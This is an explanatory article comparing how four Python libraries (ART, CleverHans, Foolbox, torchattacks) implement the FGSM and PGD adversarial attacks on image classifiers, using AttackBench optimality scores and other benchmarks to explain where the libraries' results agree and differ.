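# Do adversarial attack libraries agree? FGSM and PGD in ART, CleverHans, Foolbox and torchattacks

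## What do these libraries compute, and what does an attack success rate measure?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to see. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) point out in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that it can even be so small that storing the image with 8-bit pixel values would erase it.

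The algorithms that search for such changes are called attacks. Researchers run them against a classifier to find out how easily it breaks, and they usually take the attacks from a software library instead of writing their own. Four common Python libraries are the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), CleverHans, Foolbox and torchattacks. All four include the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. A published robustness figure therefore depends on the attack's implementation as well as the model. If two libraries give different figures for the same model under the same named attack, some of the published differences between models may actually come from the libraries.

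### What the attacker knows and may change

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which means the attacker has full access to the model's architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker lacks that access and typically attacks a substitute model, hoping the result carries over. FGSM and PGD need this access to compute a gradient, the direction in pixel space that raises the model's loss fastest. The loss $L(x,y)$ measures how badly the model does on input $x$ when the label is $y$. It is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log F_y(x)$, where $F_y(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$. The model computes these probabilities by applying the softmax function to its raw class scores, called logits.

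An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer. The formulas below are for the untargeted case.

With no limit on the change, an attacker could simply swap the image for a different one, so every evaluation sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed. The budget means nothing until someone says how to measure the change. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the altered image and the original. The ℓ∞ norm of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change:

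$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The inputs within ε of the original form the ε-ball around it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change at the same time by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each changes by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74. The same ε therefore allows different amounts of change under the two norms. The pixel scale also matters, since an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is large for pixels between 0 and 1 but negligible for pixels between 0 and 255. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the paper on ART, tells users to keep the actual data range in mind when they choose ε.

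### FGSM: one step

FGSM rests on pretending that the loss is a straight-line function of the pixels near the original image. Under that approximation,

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + \delta^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x,y),$$

and the attacker wants the $\delta$ that makes $\delta^\top g$ as large as possible within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, the answer is to push every pixel by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. For the ℓ2 norm, the answer is to go a distance ε straight along the gradient. Hence

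$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)\big) \quad (\ell_\infty), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}\Big(x + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big) \quad (\ell_2).$$

Here "clip" sets any pixel outside the valid range to the nearest valid value. Only the ℓ∞ version uses the sign of the gradient, so Foolbox's documentation calls the ℓ2 version FGM, for fast gradient method, and keeps FGSM for ℓ∞. Nicolae and colleagues use "FGSM" for both.

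The libraries' own papers do not always print these formulas correctly. The FGSM equation in the CleverHans report omits the sign function, so the step as written is ε times the raw gradient. In the ART paper, the ℓ∞ formula is right, but the ℓ2 formula is missing a minus sign, so following it literally would lower the loss where the attack should raise it. The text around both equations makes the intention clear, so these are presumably errors in the write-up and not evidence of errors in the code. Still, the code is a more reliable source for what a library computes.

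The label $y$ can be either the image's true label or the label the model predicts. The two are the same when the model classifies the image correctly. ART's untargeted FGSM uses the predicted label unless the user supplies labels, and Nicolae and colleagues advise against supplying the true ones because of an effect known as label leaking.

### PGD and BIM: many steps

The straight-line approximation gets worse with distance from the original image, and one big step may land somewhere unhelpful. PGD deals with this by taking small steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one. Let $\alpha$ be the step size and $x_t$ the image after step $t$, known as an iterate. One step of PGD is

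$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\Big(x + \text{project}\big(x_t + \alpha\, d_t - x,\; \varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $d_t$ is $\text{sign}(g_t)$ for the ℓ∞ norm and $g_t/\|g_t\|_2$ for the ℓ2 norm, with $g_t$ the gradient of the loss at $x_t$.

The attack first moves the current iterate by $\alpha$ in the chosen direction. If the total change from the original image, $\delta$, then exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$, the projection brings it back within the budget. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each component of $\delta$ to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. For ℓ2, it multiplies $\delta$ by $\min(1, \varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2)$. Finally, the attack clips the image to the valid pixel range. This cannot break the budget again, because the original image is already in that range and clipping only moves pixels closer to their original values.

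The attack can start at the clean image, $x_0 = x$, or at a random point inside the ε-ball (a random start). A user may run the whole attack several times from different random points and keep the best result. Each run after the first is called a restart.

The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD started from the clean image, and FGSM is BIM with a single step of size $\alpha = \varepsilon$. One piece of code could therefore, in principle, implement all three attacks.

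The libraries distinguish BIM from PGD in different ways. Papernot and colleagues report that PGD's inventors consider BIM essentially the same algorithm, and they associate PGD with restarting from many points in the ball. Nicolae and colleagues write that the main difference is PGD's projection back onto the ball at each iteration, but their own description of BIM includes that projection too. They also give both attacks an option for a random start. In Foolbox the two attacks are separate classes with identical parameters. They differ only in their default values for the random start, the step size and the number of steps, so changing those three settings turns BIM into PGD. Readers therefore can't tell where an attack started just because a paper calls it BIM.

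### From altered images to a single number

After the attack, the researcher shows the altered images to the model and counts. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs that the attack fools within the budget, and a report has to state which inputs it counts, since some studies leave out images that the model got wrong to begin with. Robust accuracy looks at the same outcome from the model's side. It is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack:

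$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of test images with } C(x_{\text{adv}}) = y}{\text{number of test images}},$$

where $C$ is the model's answer and $y$ the true label. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right without an attack and 400 right under attack, its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 40%.

People want to know for how many test images the ε-ball contains no point that fools the model. An attack cannot determine this, because it tries only some of the points in the ball (FGSM tries exactly one). A successful attack proves that a fooling point exists, since anyone can feed the altered image to the model and see the mistake. If the attack fails, there may be no such point, or the attack may have missed it. The measured robust accuracy is therefore equal to or higher than the true figure, and the measured ASR is equal to or lower than the true one.

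This is why a weak attack makes a model look robust. An attack that returns the image unchanged gives a robust accuracy equal to the model's ordinary accuracy. A sign error like the one in the ART paper's formula would give an even higher robust accuracy, because an attack that lowers the loss mostly helps the model. Neither failure needs to raise an error message, so the result can be mistaken for evidence that the defence works.

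In *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) measured robustness by the size of the smallest change that fools the model, averaged over many images. They noted that finding the true minimum is close to impossible in practice. Attacks are heuristics that can fail, and a failure can mislead people into thinking that a model is robust. They therefore recommended running as many attacks as possible on each image and keeping the smallest successful change.

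Their measure and the ASR both depend on the size of the smallest adversarial change for each image. The true success rate at a budget ε is the share of images whose smallest adversarial change is no larger than ε, so the smallest changes for all the images determine the success rate at every budget.

### Where the libraries came from, and the problem they set out to solve

CleverHans is the oldest of the four libraries, first released in 2016. Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM, and Nicolas Papernot maintained it in its early years. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the faces of the people around him.

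Papernot and colleagues presented CleverHans as a standard reference for attack implementations. They argued that benchmarks built on different implementations of an attack are not comparable, because high accuracy might result from a robust model or a weak implementation. A shared implementation does make scores comparable, but it does not justify their further claim that a researcher who uses CleverHans can be assured that high accuracy means a robust model. If the attack is weak, every model measured with it will look too robust. Their report gives a test accuracy of 97.9% under FGSM with an ε of 0.3 as an example of good practice, but high accuracy against this single-step attack is weak evidence that no better attack exists.

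Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, at the University of Tübingen, released a second reference implementation, Foolbox, in 2017, partly because "implementations of the same attack often differ in many details" and so do not allow direct comparison. FGSM in CleverHans took one step of size ε, which the user set. Foolbox's FGSM took no ε from the user and instead computed the gradient once, then searched along the sign direction for the smallest step that fooled the model.

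The two procedures can disagree even about whether an image is vulnerable at a given budget. A straight line that leaves the region of the correct class may enter it again further on, so a step of 0.1 can fool the model where a step of 0.3 does not. The search would record a success within a budget of 0.3, and the single step would record a failure. (ART's FGSM offers a similar search as an option, which tries multiples of a small step until one works or the budget runs out.)

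CleverHans and Foolbox developers also expected results to change between versions, and their version numbering rules account for this. In CleverHans, a bug fix that changes a benchmark result changes the first part of the version number, so results from versions 2.0 and 2.1 should be comparable. In Foolbox, Rauber and colleagues allowed changes that affect results to alter only the second part, so results from versions that differ only there may not be comparable. Both groups asked researchers to report the version number along with the attack and its settings.

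IBM Research started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and Nicolae and colleagues described its version 0.4.0 in 2018. They wanted to spare people from reading original papers and comparing several implementations of one algorithm. IBM later donated the project to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. Hoki Kim wrote torchattacks, the youngest of the four libraries. RepositoryStats' *Harry24k / adversarial-attacks-pytorch* dates its code repository to April 2019. The catalogue entry *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2024) describes it as a library for generating adversarial examples and verifying the robustness of models in PyTorch, the deep-learning framework. It works only with PyTorch.

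The other three libraries support more frameworks. CleverHans began as a TensorFlow library and has supported JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 since version 4.0.0. Foolbox supports the same three, after what PyPI's *Foolbox* describes as a rewrite from scratch for version 3. ART supports the most. PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and several libraries for other kinds of model, such as scikit-learn and XGBoost. NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0* records the removal of support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet.

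None of the four libraries showed much sign of active development in 2026, though ART came closest. Its latest version as of June was 1.20.1, released in July 2025 according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, and its repository last changed in December 2025 according to OpenTrain AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw in versions up to and including 1.20.1 that lets a malicious model file run code when one of ART's components loads it. The flaw does not affect what FGSM or PGD computes.

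Foolbox was at version 3.3.4, then more than two years old. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, counted no commits to it in the year to June 2026, although it dates the last push to the repository to December 2025. CleverHans 4.0.0 was released in July 2021. Snyk, a security company that tracks packages, rates its maintenance as inactive, although the project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms still includes the phrase "continual development". piwheels' *torchattacks* page lists version 3.5.1, from October 2023, as the last release, and DepScope's *torchattacks* page gives the library's maintenance 0 points out of 25.

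With so little development under way, a difference found in the current releases is likely to remain for a while. That helps anyone comparing the libraries, but nobody seems to be working on removing such differences. The old code also has to run with newer frameworks. The Foolbox developers list PyTorch 1.10.1 as the version they test with, and the CleverHans developers list PyTorch 1.7.

### Three meanings of "the same attack"

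Attacks with the same name can compute different things, so two researchers who both "ran PGD" may have run very different attacks. Early versions of Foolbox's FGSM, for example, used the same gradient as CleverHans's FGSM, but they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the model's prediction, while CleverHans applied a perturbation of a fixed size.

A stronger sense requires both researchers to use the same settings, meaning the same norm, ε, step size, number of steps and choice of starting point. A careful methods section reports these, but matching them is hard because libraries can interpret the same number differently. Foolbox, for example, takes the step size of PGD as a fraction of ε unless the user asks for an absolute value, so entering the same number in Foolbox and in a library that expects pixel units gives two different attacks. Even when the settings match, the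 attacks can still differ in details that have no setting, such as the exact form of the loss or the random numbers used for a random start.

In the strictest sense, two attacks are the same if, given the same model and image, they produce the same sequence of iterates $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, pixel by pixel, up to rounding error. One can test this by saving the iterates from both libraries and subtracting them. If the iterates first differ at step 3, the libraries do something different at that step, and the search for the cause can start there. If all the iterates agree but the success rates still differ, the cause must lie in how the library picks an image to return or how successes are counted.

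Most published comparisons use only the success rate, which is a much coarser test because two attacks can each succeed on 600 of 1,000 images without succeeding on the same 600.

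## What happens when the libraries are tested side by side?

Most of the evidence comes from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks against the same models and scored each by how small a change it needed to fool them. FGSM scored almost the same in every library. PGD scores varied, and on one model ART's version scored 18 points lower (out of 100) than Foolbox's. A much smaller comparison by Hoki Kim, who wrote torchattacks, found no difference in success between libraries for either attack. This is compatible with the *AttackBench* results, which measured the size of the change instead.

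### How AttackBench runs an attack

The implementations come from ART, CleverHans, Foolbox, torchattacks and two further libraries, AdvLib and DeepRobust. Where the inventors of an attack had published their own code, Cinà and colleagues ran that too. The targets are nine image classifiers. Four of them work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and five on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 models matter most here, because only for them does the paper print results library by library:

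- C1 is an ordinary network with no defence.
- C2 has a certified defence, meaning that its training aims at robustness one can prove mathematically.
- C3 went through adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) in a form meant to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.
- C4 has a defence that obfuscates gradients, so that they tell the attacker little.
- C5 combines adversarial training with data augmentation.

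Each attack ran on all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set or on 5,000 images from ImageNet. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its breakdown (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) adds up to 650.

Cinà and colleagues limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. A forward pass computes the model's output and a backward pass computes the gradient. One step of PGD needs one of each, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps. They left the other settings at each library's defaults.

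The benchmark needs an exception for ε, the perturbation budget, because FGSM and PGD can't run without one. Since the benchmark is meant to find the smallest change that fools the model, it searches for the smallest ε that works on each image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the search starts at 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that works, and then it repeatedly tries the midpoint between them. Suppose the attack fools the model at any budget of 3/255 or more. The search fails at 1/255 and 2/255, succeeds at 4/255, and uses its remaining runs to narrow the gap between 2/255 and 4/255.

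The search's ten runs have to share the 2,000 passes, so the benchmark also overrides the default number of steps. The tables show about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes per image for Foolbox's and torchattacks' PGD, or 99 steps per run. (FGSM's 20 backward passes suggest that it got 20 runs instead of ten.) PGD keeps its defaults only for step size, random start, restarts and loss.

AttackBench puts a wrapper around the model to count passes without changing the attack's code. Once an attack has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct answer for the image and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also checks every altered image the attack sends to the model and saves the adversarial example closest to the original.

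### The optimality score

For each image, the benchmark records the size of the smallest adversarial change that the attack found. These distances give a curve of robust accuracy against ε. With a strong attack, the curve falls quickly as ε increases, leaving little area under it.

Write $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ for the model's robust accuracy under attack $a$ at budget ε, and $\rho$ for its ordinary accuracy. The area is

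$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

For comparison, Cinà and colleagues construct an imaginary best attack $a^*$, which gets the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. The upper limit $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which $a^*$ fools the model on every image. The optimality of attack $a$ is then

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{a^*}}.$$

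(The paper prints $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ where this formula has $\rho$. Read literally, that would be the robust accuracy at $\varepsilon_0$, but the text makes clear that they mean ordinary accuracy.)

An attack that never succeeds scores 0, because the area under its curve is $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$. An attack that matches $a^*$ on every image scores 1, or 100%. The reference is only as good as the attacks in the benchmark, so an attack can score 100% without finding the true smallest change.

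The formula is easier to interpret in terms of distances. The area $A_a$ equals the average distance over the test images, with any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$ and images that the model got wrong from the start counted as 0. Hence

$$\xi_a = \frac{\sum_i \big(\varepsilon_0 - \min(d_i, \varepsilon_0)\big)}{\sum_i \big(\varepsilon_0 - d_i^*\big)},$$

where the sums run over the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, $d_i$ is the attack's distance for image $i$, and $d_i^*$ is the best distance that any attack found.

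For four such images, the best known distances might be 1, 2, 3 and 4 in units of 1/255, so $\varepsilon_0 = 4$, and the attack under test might need 1, 3, 3 and 6. The denominator is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 and the numerator is 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 5, which gives an optimality of 5/6, or 83%. At a budget of 3/255, the attack fools the model on three of the four images, as many as the best attack. At 2/255, it fools the model on one image and the best attack does so on two. Two attacks can therefore have the same ASR at the budget a paper uses and still differ in optimality.

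The score also depends heavily on the hardest image, because that image sets $\varepsilon_0$. If both attacks needed 40 for the fourth image, the same weakness on the second image would lower the score only to 113/114, or 99%. A ten-point gap may therefore reflect very different shortfalls on different models, so comparisons are safest within a single model.

### Under ℓ∞, FGSM matches and PGD does not

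The table gives the optimality of the ℓ∞ attacks in percent, based on the per-model results from Cinà and colleagues. The last column is the average over the five models.

| Attack | Library | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ART, CleverHans, DeepRobust, Foolbox, torchattacks | 56.2 | 84.1 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 60.3 | 62.9 |
| PGD | Foolbox | 95.4 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 76.0 | 94.6 | 91.2 |
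| PGD | torchattacks | 88.6 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 97.8 | 89.4 |
| PGD | ART | 77.4 | 95.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 96.8 | 88.2 |
| PGD | DeepRobust | 86.0 | 94.7 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 97.9 | 89.1 |
| PGD | AdvLib | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| BIM | Foolbox | 98.4 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 83.5 | 98.0 | 94.6 |

FGSM needs only one row because all five libraries score the same on every model, to the last printed digit. One would expect this of an attack with no setting besides ε. The agreement does not measure the attack's strength, and FGSM is among the five weakest ℓ∞ attacks in the benchmark.

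With PGD, scores differ between libraries, and the ranking depends on the model. On the undefended model C1, Foolbox scores 95.4, torchattacks 88.6 and ART 77.4. On C5, the same Foolbox attack scores lowest at 94.6, behind ART at 96.8 and torchattacks at 97.8. Foolbox is also well ahead on C3, but on C2 and C4 it is last again and ART is first.

The three libraries' averages are within three points of one another, although the gap on C1 alone is 18 points. Which library has the strongest PGD therefore depends on the model being attacked. The most likely cause of these differences is the default step size, which Foolbox sets relative to ε, while ART and torchattacks fix it in pixel units.

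Foolbox's BIM and PGD differ here only in their defaults for the random start and the step size, because the benchmark overrides the number of steps. Those defaults separate their results by 1.7 points (on C2) to 7.5 points (on C4). On C2 and C5, the gaps between Foolbox, torchattacks and ART are no larger than the gap between Foolbox's own BIM and PGD. On C1, C3 and C4, the libraries differ by more than that.

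### The ranking changes again under ℓ2

| Attack | Library | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ART | 45.1 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 36.0 |
| FGSM | CleverHans | 44.3 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 36.0 |
| FGSM | DeepRobust | 45.5 | 45.1 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| FGSM | Foolbox | 45.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| PGD | ART | 96.1 | 63.9 | 86.6 | 72.3 | 93.3 |
| PGD | Foolbox | 93.6 | 60.6 | 87.3 | 70.6 | 86.4 |
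| PGD | torchattacks | 93.9 | 68.9 | 77.1 | 80.3 | 94.9 |
| PGD | AdvLib | 78.5 | 19.5 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 29.4 |
| PGD | DeepRobust | 51.4 | 62.7 | 45.2 | 66.6 | 67.6 |
| BIM | ART | 34.2 | 13.6 | 0.7 | 40.4 | 23.8 |
| BIM | Foolbox | 97.4 | 71.5 | 95.0 | 82.2 | 95.3 |

Under ℓ2, the libraries' FGSM results no longer match to the last digit, but they stay within 1.2 points of one another. The PGD results differ least on C1, the model where they differed most under ℓ∞. ART, Foolbox and torchattacks are within 2.5 points of one another there, and ART moves from last to first. On the other four models, the spread among these three libraries is between 8 and 10 points. Torchattacks leads on C2, C4 and C5 and is last on C3.

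Some of the ℓ2 attacks also fail on many images. ART's PGD found no adversarial example at any budget tested for about 13% of the images on C2 and 15% on C4, while Foolbox's PGD failed on fewer than 1% on either. DeepRobust's PGD had a success rate of only 9.5% on C5, even with no limit on ε.

ART's BIM results are the strangest. On C3, BIM scores 0.7 and ART's PGD scores 86.6, although the two algorithms are nearly the same in theory. A different starting point can't plausibly explain a gap of 86 points. Perhaps the ℓ2 budget never reached the attack in the correct form, but that is a guess, and the scores alone don't show whether the fault lies in the library or in the code that called it.

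Some other attacks differ even more between implementations, most strikingly APGD, a variant of PGD that adapts its own step size. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, APGD averages 90.9 on CIFAR-10 in its inventors' code but only about 26 in ART, where extra restarts use up the passes. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the inventors' code scores 39.1 and AdvLib's version scores 97; the two maximise different losses by default. Cinà and colleagues also found bugs that made attacks crash, but the ones they describe are not in FGSM or PGD.

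### How far the scores can be trusted

AttackBench compares libraries at their default settings, so it can't separate differences in their code from differences in their settings. If a user gave ART and Foolbox the same step size and starting point, the 18-point gap on C1 might disappear. The scores approximate what someone would get by installing a library and changing as little as possible. They aren't exact because such a user would keep the default number of steps, which the benchmark replaces.

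AttackBench's wrapper makes some libraries look better than they are. Many attack implementations return the last iterate even when only an earlier one fooled the model, so a user would see a failure. AttackBench keeps the best iterate that passed through the model and records a success, so the real differences between libraries may be larger than the published ones. For each image, Cinà and colleagues save the distances for both the returned example and the best one, so one could count how often this happens from their raw files.

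Keeping the best iterate may also favour attacks that start from the clean image. Their first few iterates are close to the original, and if one of them fools the model, the benchmark records a distance well below the ε of that run. An attack with a random start usually skips these close iterates. This could partly explain why Foolbox's BIM beats Foolbox's PGD on all ten combinations of model and norm.

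The ASR column in the AttackBench tables is easy to misread. It gives the share of images fooled at any budget whatsoever, and it includes the images that the model got wrong without an attack. With no limit on the change, a working attack should reach 100%, and the ℓ∞ versions of PGD all reach at least 99.4%. So the column is a check for broken attacks, and it can't be compared with the success rates at 8/255 that most papers report. (In the version that the AAAI conference published in 2025, Cinà and colleagues write that a value "different from zero" indicates an incorrectly applied attack. They presumably had robust accuracy in mind.)

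Optimality scores are also hard to interpret for attacks that often fail. Torchattacks' APGD broke down when it received images in batches, and on C1 the table shows one forward pass and no backward passes for it. It can't have done anything useful without a gradient, so its ASR of 5.2% probably consists of images that the model misclassified anyway. By the published definition of optimality it should score about 0, but its score in the table is 66.0, almost ten points more than FGSM's, so the calculation must treat failures differently from the definition. This hardly affects the ℓ∞ comparison of PGD, where failures are rare, but it does affect the ℓ2 scores of DeepRobust's PGD, and of ART's PGD on C2 and C4.

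The tables also have no results for CleverHans's PGD, only for its FGSM and one other attack. For ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues dropped many implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10 and printed only the five best attacks for each norm, so the tables don't compare the libraries' versions of FGSM or PGD on those larger images. Each score comes without a measure of how much it would vary between runs. With 10,000 images, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points, but it might explain a few tenths of a point between two versions of PGD with random starts.

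### A test at fixed budgets

Kim's comparison is closer to what most researchers do with these libraries. In the project description for version 3.2.6 of torchattacks, Kim, in *Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch*, reports robust accuracy on the first 50 test images of CIFAR-10 for three models. One is undefended, and the other two, called Wong2020Fast and Rice2020Overfitting, come from published work on defences. The same attacks ran in torchattacks, Foolbox and ART:

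| Attack | Library | Undefended | Wong2020Fast | Rice2020Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (ℓ∞) | all three | 34% | 48% | 62% |
| PGD (ℓ∞) | all three | 0% | 44% | 58% |
| PGD (ℓ2) | all three | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| CW (ℓ2) | torchattacks | 0% | 14% | 22% |
| CW (ℓ2) | Foolbox | 0% | 32% | 34% |
| CW (ℓ2) | ART | 0% | 24% | 26% |

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack searches directly for a small change and does not take a fixed ε. Its results show that the test could detect a large disagreement between libraries, and there was none for FGSM or PGD.

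Fifty images are too few to reveal small differences, however. Each image accounts for two percentage points, and even if two libraries had agreed on all 50, they could still disagree on up to about 6% of images in general (at the usual 95% confidence level).

The undefended model explains most of the apparent conflict with AttackBench. It seems to be the same network as C1, where AttackBench found the largest gap between the three libraries. In Kim's test, all three versions of PGD fooled the model on every image, so the robust accuracy of 0% could not show any difference between them. At a budget that large, an attack that needs twice the smallest possible change can do as well as one that finds the smallest. AttackBench also covers small budgets, where the PGD versions' results differ.

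The two defended models leave more room for the libraries to differ, but the results still agree. The identical results suggest that Kim used matched settings, though the description doesn't list ε, step size or number of steps beside the results and refers readers to a notebook. A test with 50 images could also be too coarse to show small differences. Kim's figures are therefore good evidence that the libraries can agree closely at a fixed budget, but only weak evidence of how close the agreement is.

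### Timings without success rates

A third comparison includes CleverHans's PGD but measures only speed. In *AdvSecureNet*, Catal and Günther (2024) introduced a new attack library and timed it against older ones on the CIFAR-10 training set, with a ResNet-50 network and a single graphics card. A 20-step PGD took 11.0 minutes in ART, 3.87 in CleverHans and 3.67 in Foolbox. FGSM took 0.82, 0.25 and 0.38 minutes respectively. The test did not include torchattacks.

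These figures suggest that ART is about three times slower for PGD. Catal and Günther print no success rates, so the table would look the same even if one library's attack had failed on every image. These comparisons therefore include a running time for CleverHans's PGD but no success rate to compare with those of the other libraries.

The speed ratio between libraries varies from test to test. In Kim's test on the undefended model, ℓ∞ PGD took 1,384 milliseconds in ART, 354 in Foolbox and 174 in torchattacks, so ART took about eight times as long as torchattacks. In AttackBench's run on C1, the times were 799, 727 and 696 seconds respectively, so ART took only 15% longer than torchattacks. Speed can still affect robustness figures indirectly, since a researcher with a slow library may use fewer steps or restarts.

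### What has appeared since

The AttackBench project has published no newer scores for FGSM or PGD. In August 2025 its website listed the same 102 implementations and 815 comparisons as the paper. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short follow-up, restates the earlier findings and advises practitioners to audit an attack's implementation before relying on it. Its main example is the fall in APGD's optimality from 90.9% to 26% in ART, but it does not mention that this result is for the ℓ1 norm. Under ℓ∞, which is far more common in robustness papers, ART's APGD averaged 77.5%, still about 20 points behind the inventors' version.

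In *AttackBenchLib*, Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark as a Python library with optional wrappers for ART, CleverHans, Foolbox and torchattacks. A user can load an attack by name, such as ART's PGD, run it on a chosen model and get the benchmark's statistics. The package description has no new results, but the library makes it much easier to repeat the comparison with current releases.

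## Why does FGSM agree almost exactly?

Under the ℓ∞ norm, a programmer implementing FGSM has very little to decide. Once the user chooses the model, image, label and ε, the attack computes one gradient and uses only the signs of its components. Its step size is ε, and none of the four libraries starts it from a random point by default.

### A two-pixel example

Take an image with only two pixels, $x = (0.95,\ 0.50)$, where valid values run from 0 to 1, and a model with two classes. Suppose the logit of the correct class exceeds the logit of the wrong class by

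$$m(x) = 1.33 - 3x_1 + 4x_2.$$

The model is right whenever $m$ is positive. For this image $m = 0.48$, so the model is right, and it gives the wrong class a probability of $q = 1/(1+e^{m}) \approx 0.38$. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$g = q\,(3,\,-4) \approx (1.15,\ -1.53).$$

With ε = 0.1, FGSM then does three things:

1. It takes the signs of the gradient, which are $(1, -1)$.
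2. It adds ε times the signs to the image, which gives $(1.05,\ 0.40)$.
3. It clips the result to the valid range, which gives $(1.00,\ 0.40)$.

At this point $m = -0.07$, so the attack has fooled the model.

Multiplying the gradient by any positive number $c$ would not have changed the answer, because $\text{sign}(c\,g) = \text{sign}(g)$. This removes a common difference between libraries. Attacks usually process many images at once, and some code sums their losses while other code averages them. If the model treats each image independently, the other losses don't depend on this image's pixels, so averaging over a batch of $B$ images instead of summing divides this image's gradient by $B$. In the batches of 128 that Cinà and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the gradient above would shrink to about $(0.0090,\ -0.0119)$, but its signs would still be $(1, -1)$, so the altered image would be the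 same.

The exceptions are gradient components very close to zero. If such a component rounds to zero, its sign is zero and the pixel doesn't change. If a rounding error flips the sign, the pixel moves by ε in the wrong direction, and the two libraries' images differ there by 2ε, the most the budget allows. This should rarely affect whether the attack succeeds, because the loss hardly depends on a pixel whose gradient is near zero. But if a few pixels differ by exactly 2ε between two libraries' FGSM images, rounding is the probable cause.

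Taking the sign of the gradient removes only differences of scale, so a library that used a loss with a gradient in a different direction could still produce a different image.

This also explains why the AttackBench scores match to the last printed digit. If every library produces the same image at the first ε the benchmark tries, the search chooses the same second ε for each library, and so on until it reaches the same final distance.

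### The function in each library

The torchattacks code is hardly longer than the formula. It computes the cross-entropy with PyTorch's default setting, which averages over the batch. It then takes the gradient with respect to the images, adds ε times the gradient's sign to them, and clips the result to [0, 1]. It supports only the ℓ∞ norm.

CleverHans's PyTorch function does the same with more options. The French research institute IRT SystemX keeps an adapted copy in one of its projects (*Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/fast_gradient_method.py*, 2025). The user chooses the ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. The function averages the cross-entropy over the batch and passes the gradient to a helper, which turns it into a step of size ε. The function clips the result only if the user supplies limits for the pixel values. If the user supplies no labels, it uses the model's own predictions.

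That choice of labels can't affect the AttackBench scores, because it matters only for images the model already gets wrong, and AttackBench counts their distance as 0 either way.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) calls its version of FGSM the Fast Gradient Method. Its documentation lists two options that would change the result, random starts and a search for the smallest successful step, and both are off by default. Foolbox lists only one option for its current FGSM, a random start, which is also off by default.

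| Library | ε if the user sets none | Options that can change the untargeted ℓ∞ result at a given ε |
|---|---|---|
| torchattacks | 8/255 (about 0.031) | none |
| CleverHans (PyTorch) | no default | labels, clipping limits |
| ART | 0.3 | labels, random starts, search for the smallest step |
| Foolbox 3 | no default | random start |

With these options at their defaults and the same labels and pixel range, all four libraries should compute the same formula. The largest remaining practical difference is the default ε, which is almost ten times as large in ART as in torchattacks. A user who ran both without setting ε would get very different success rates.

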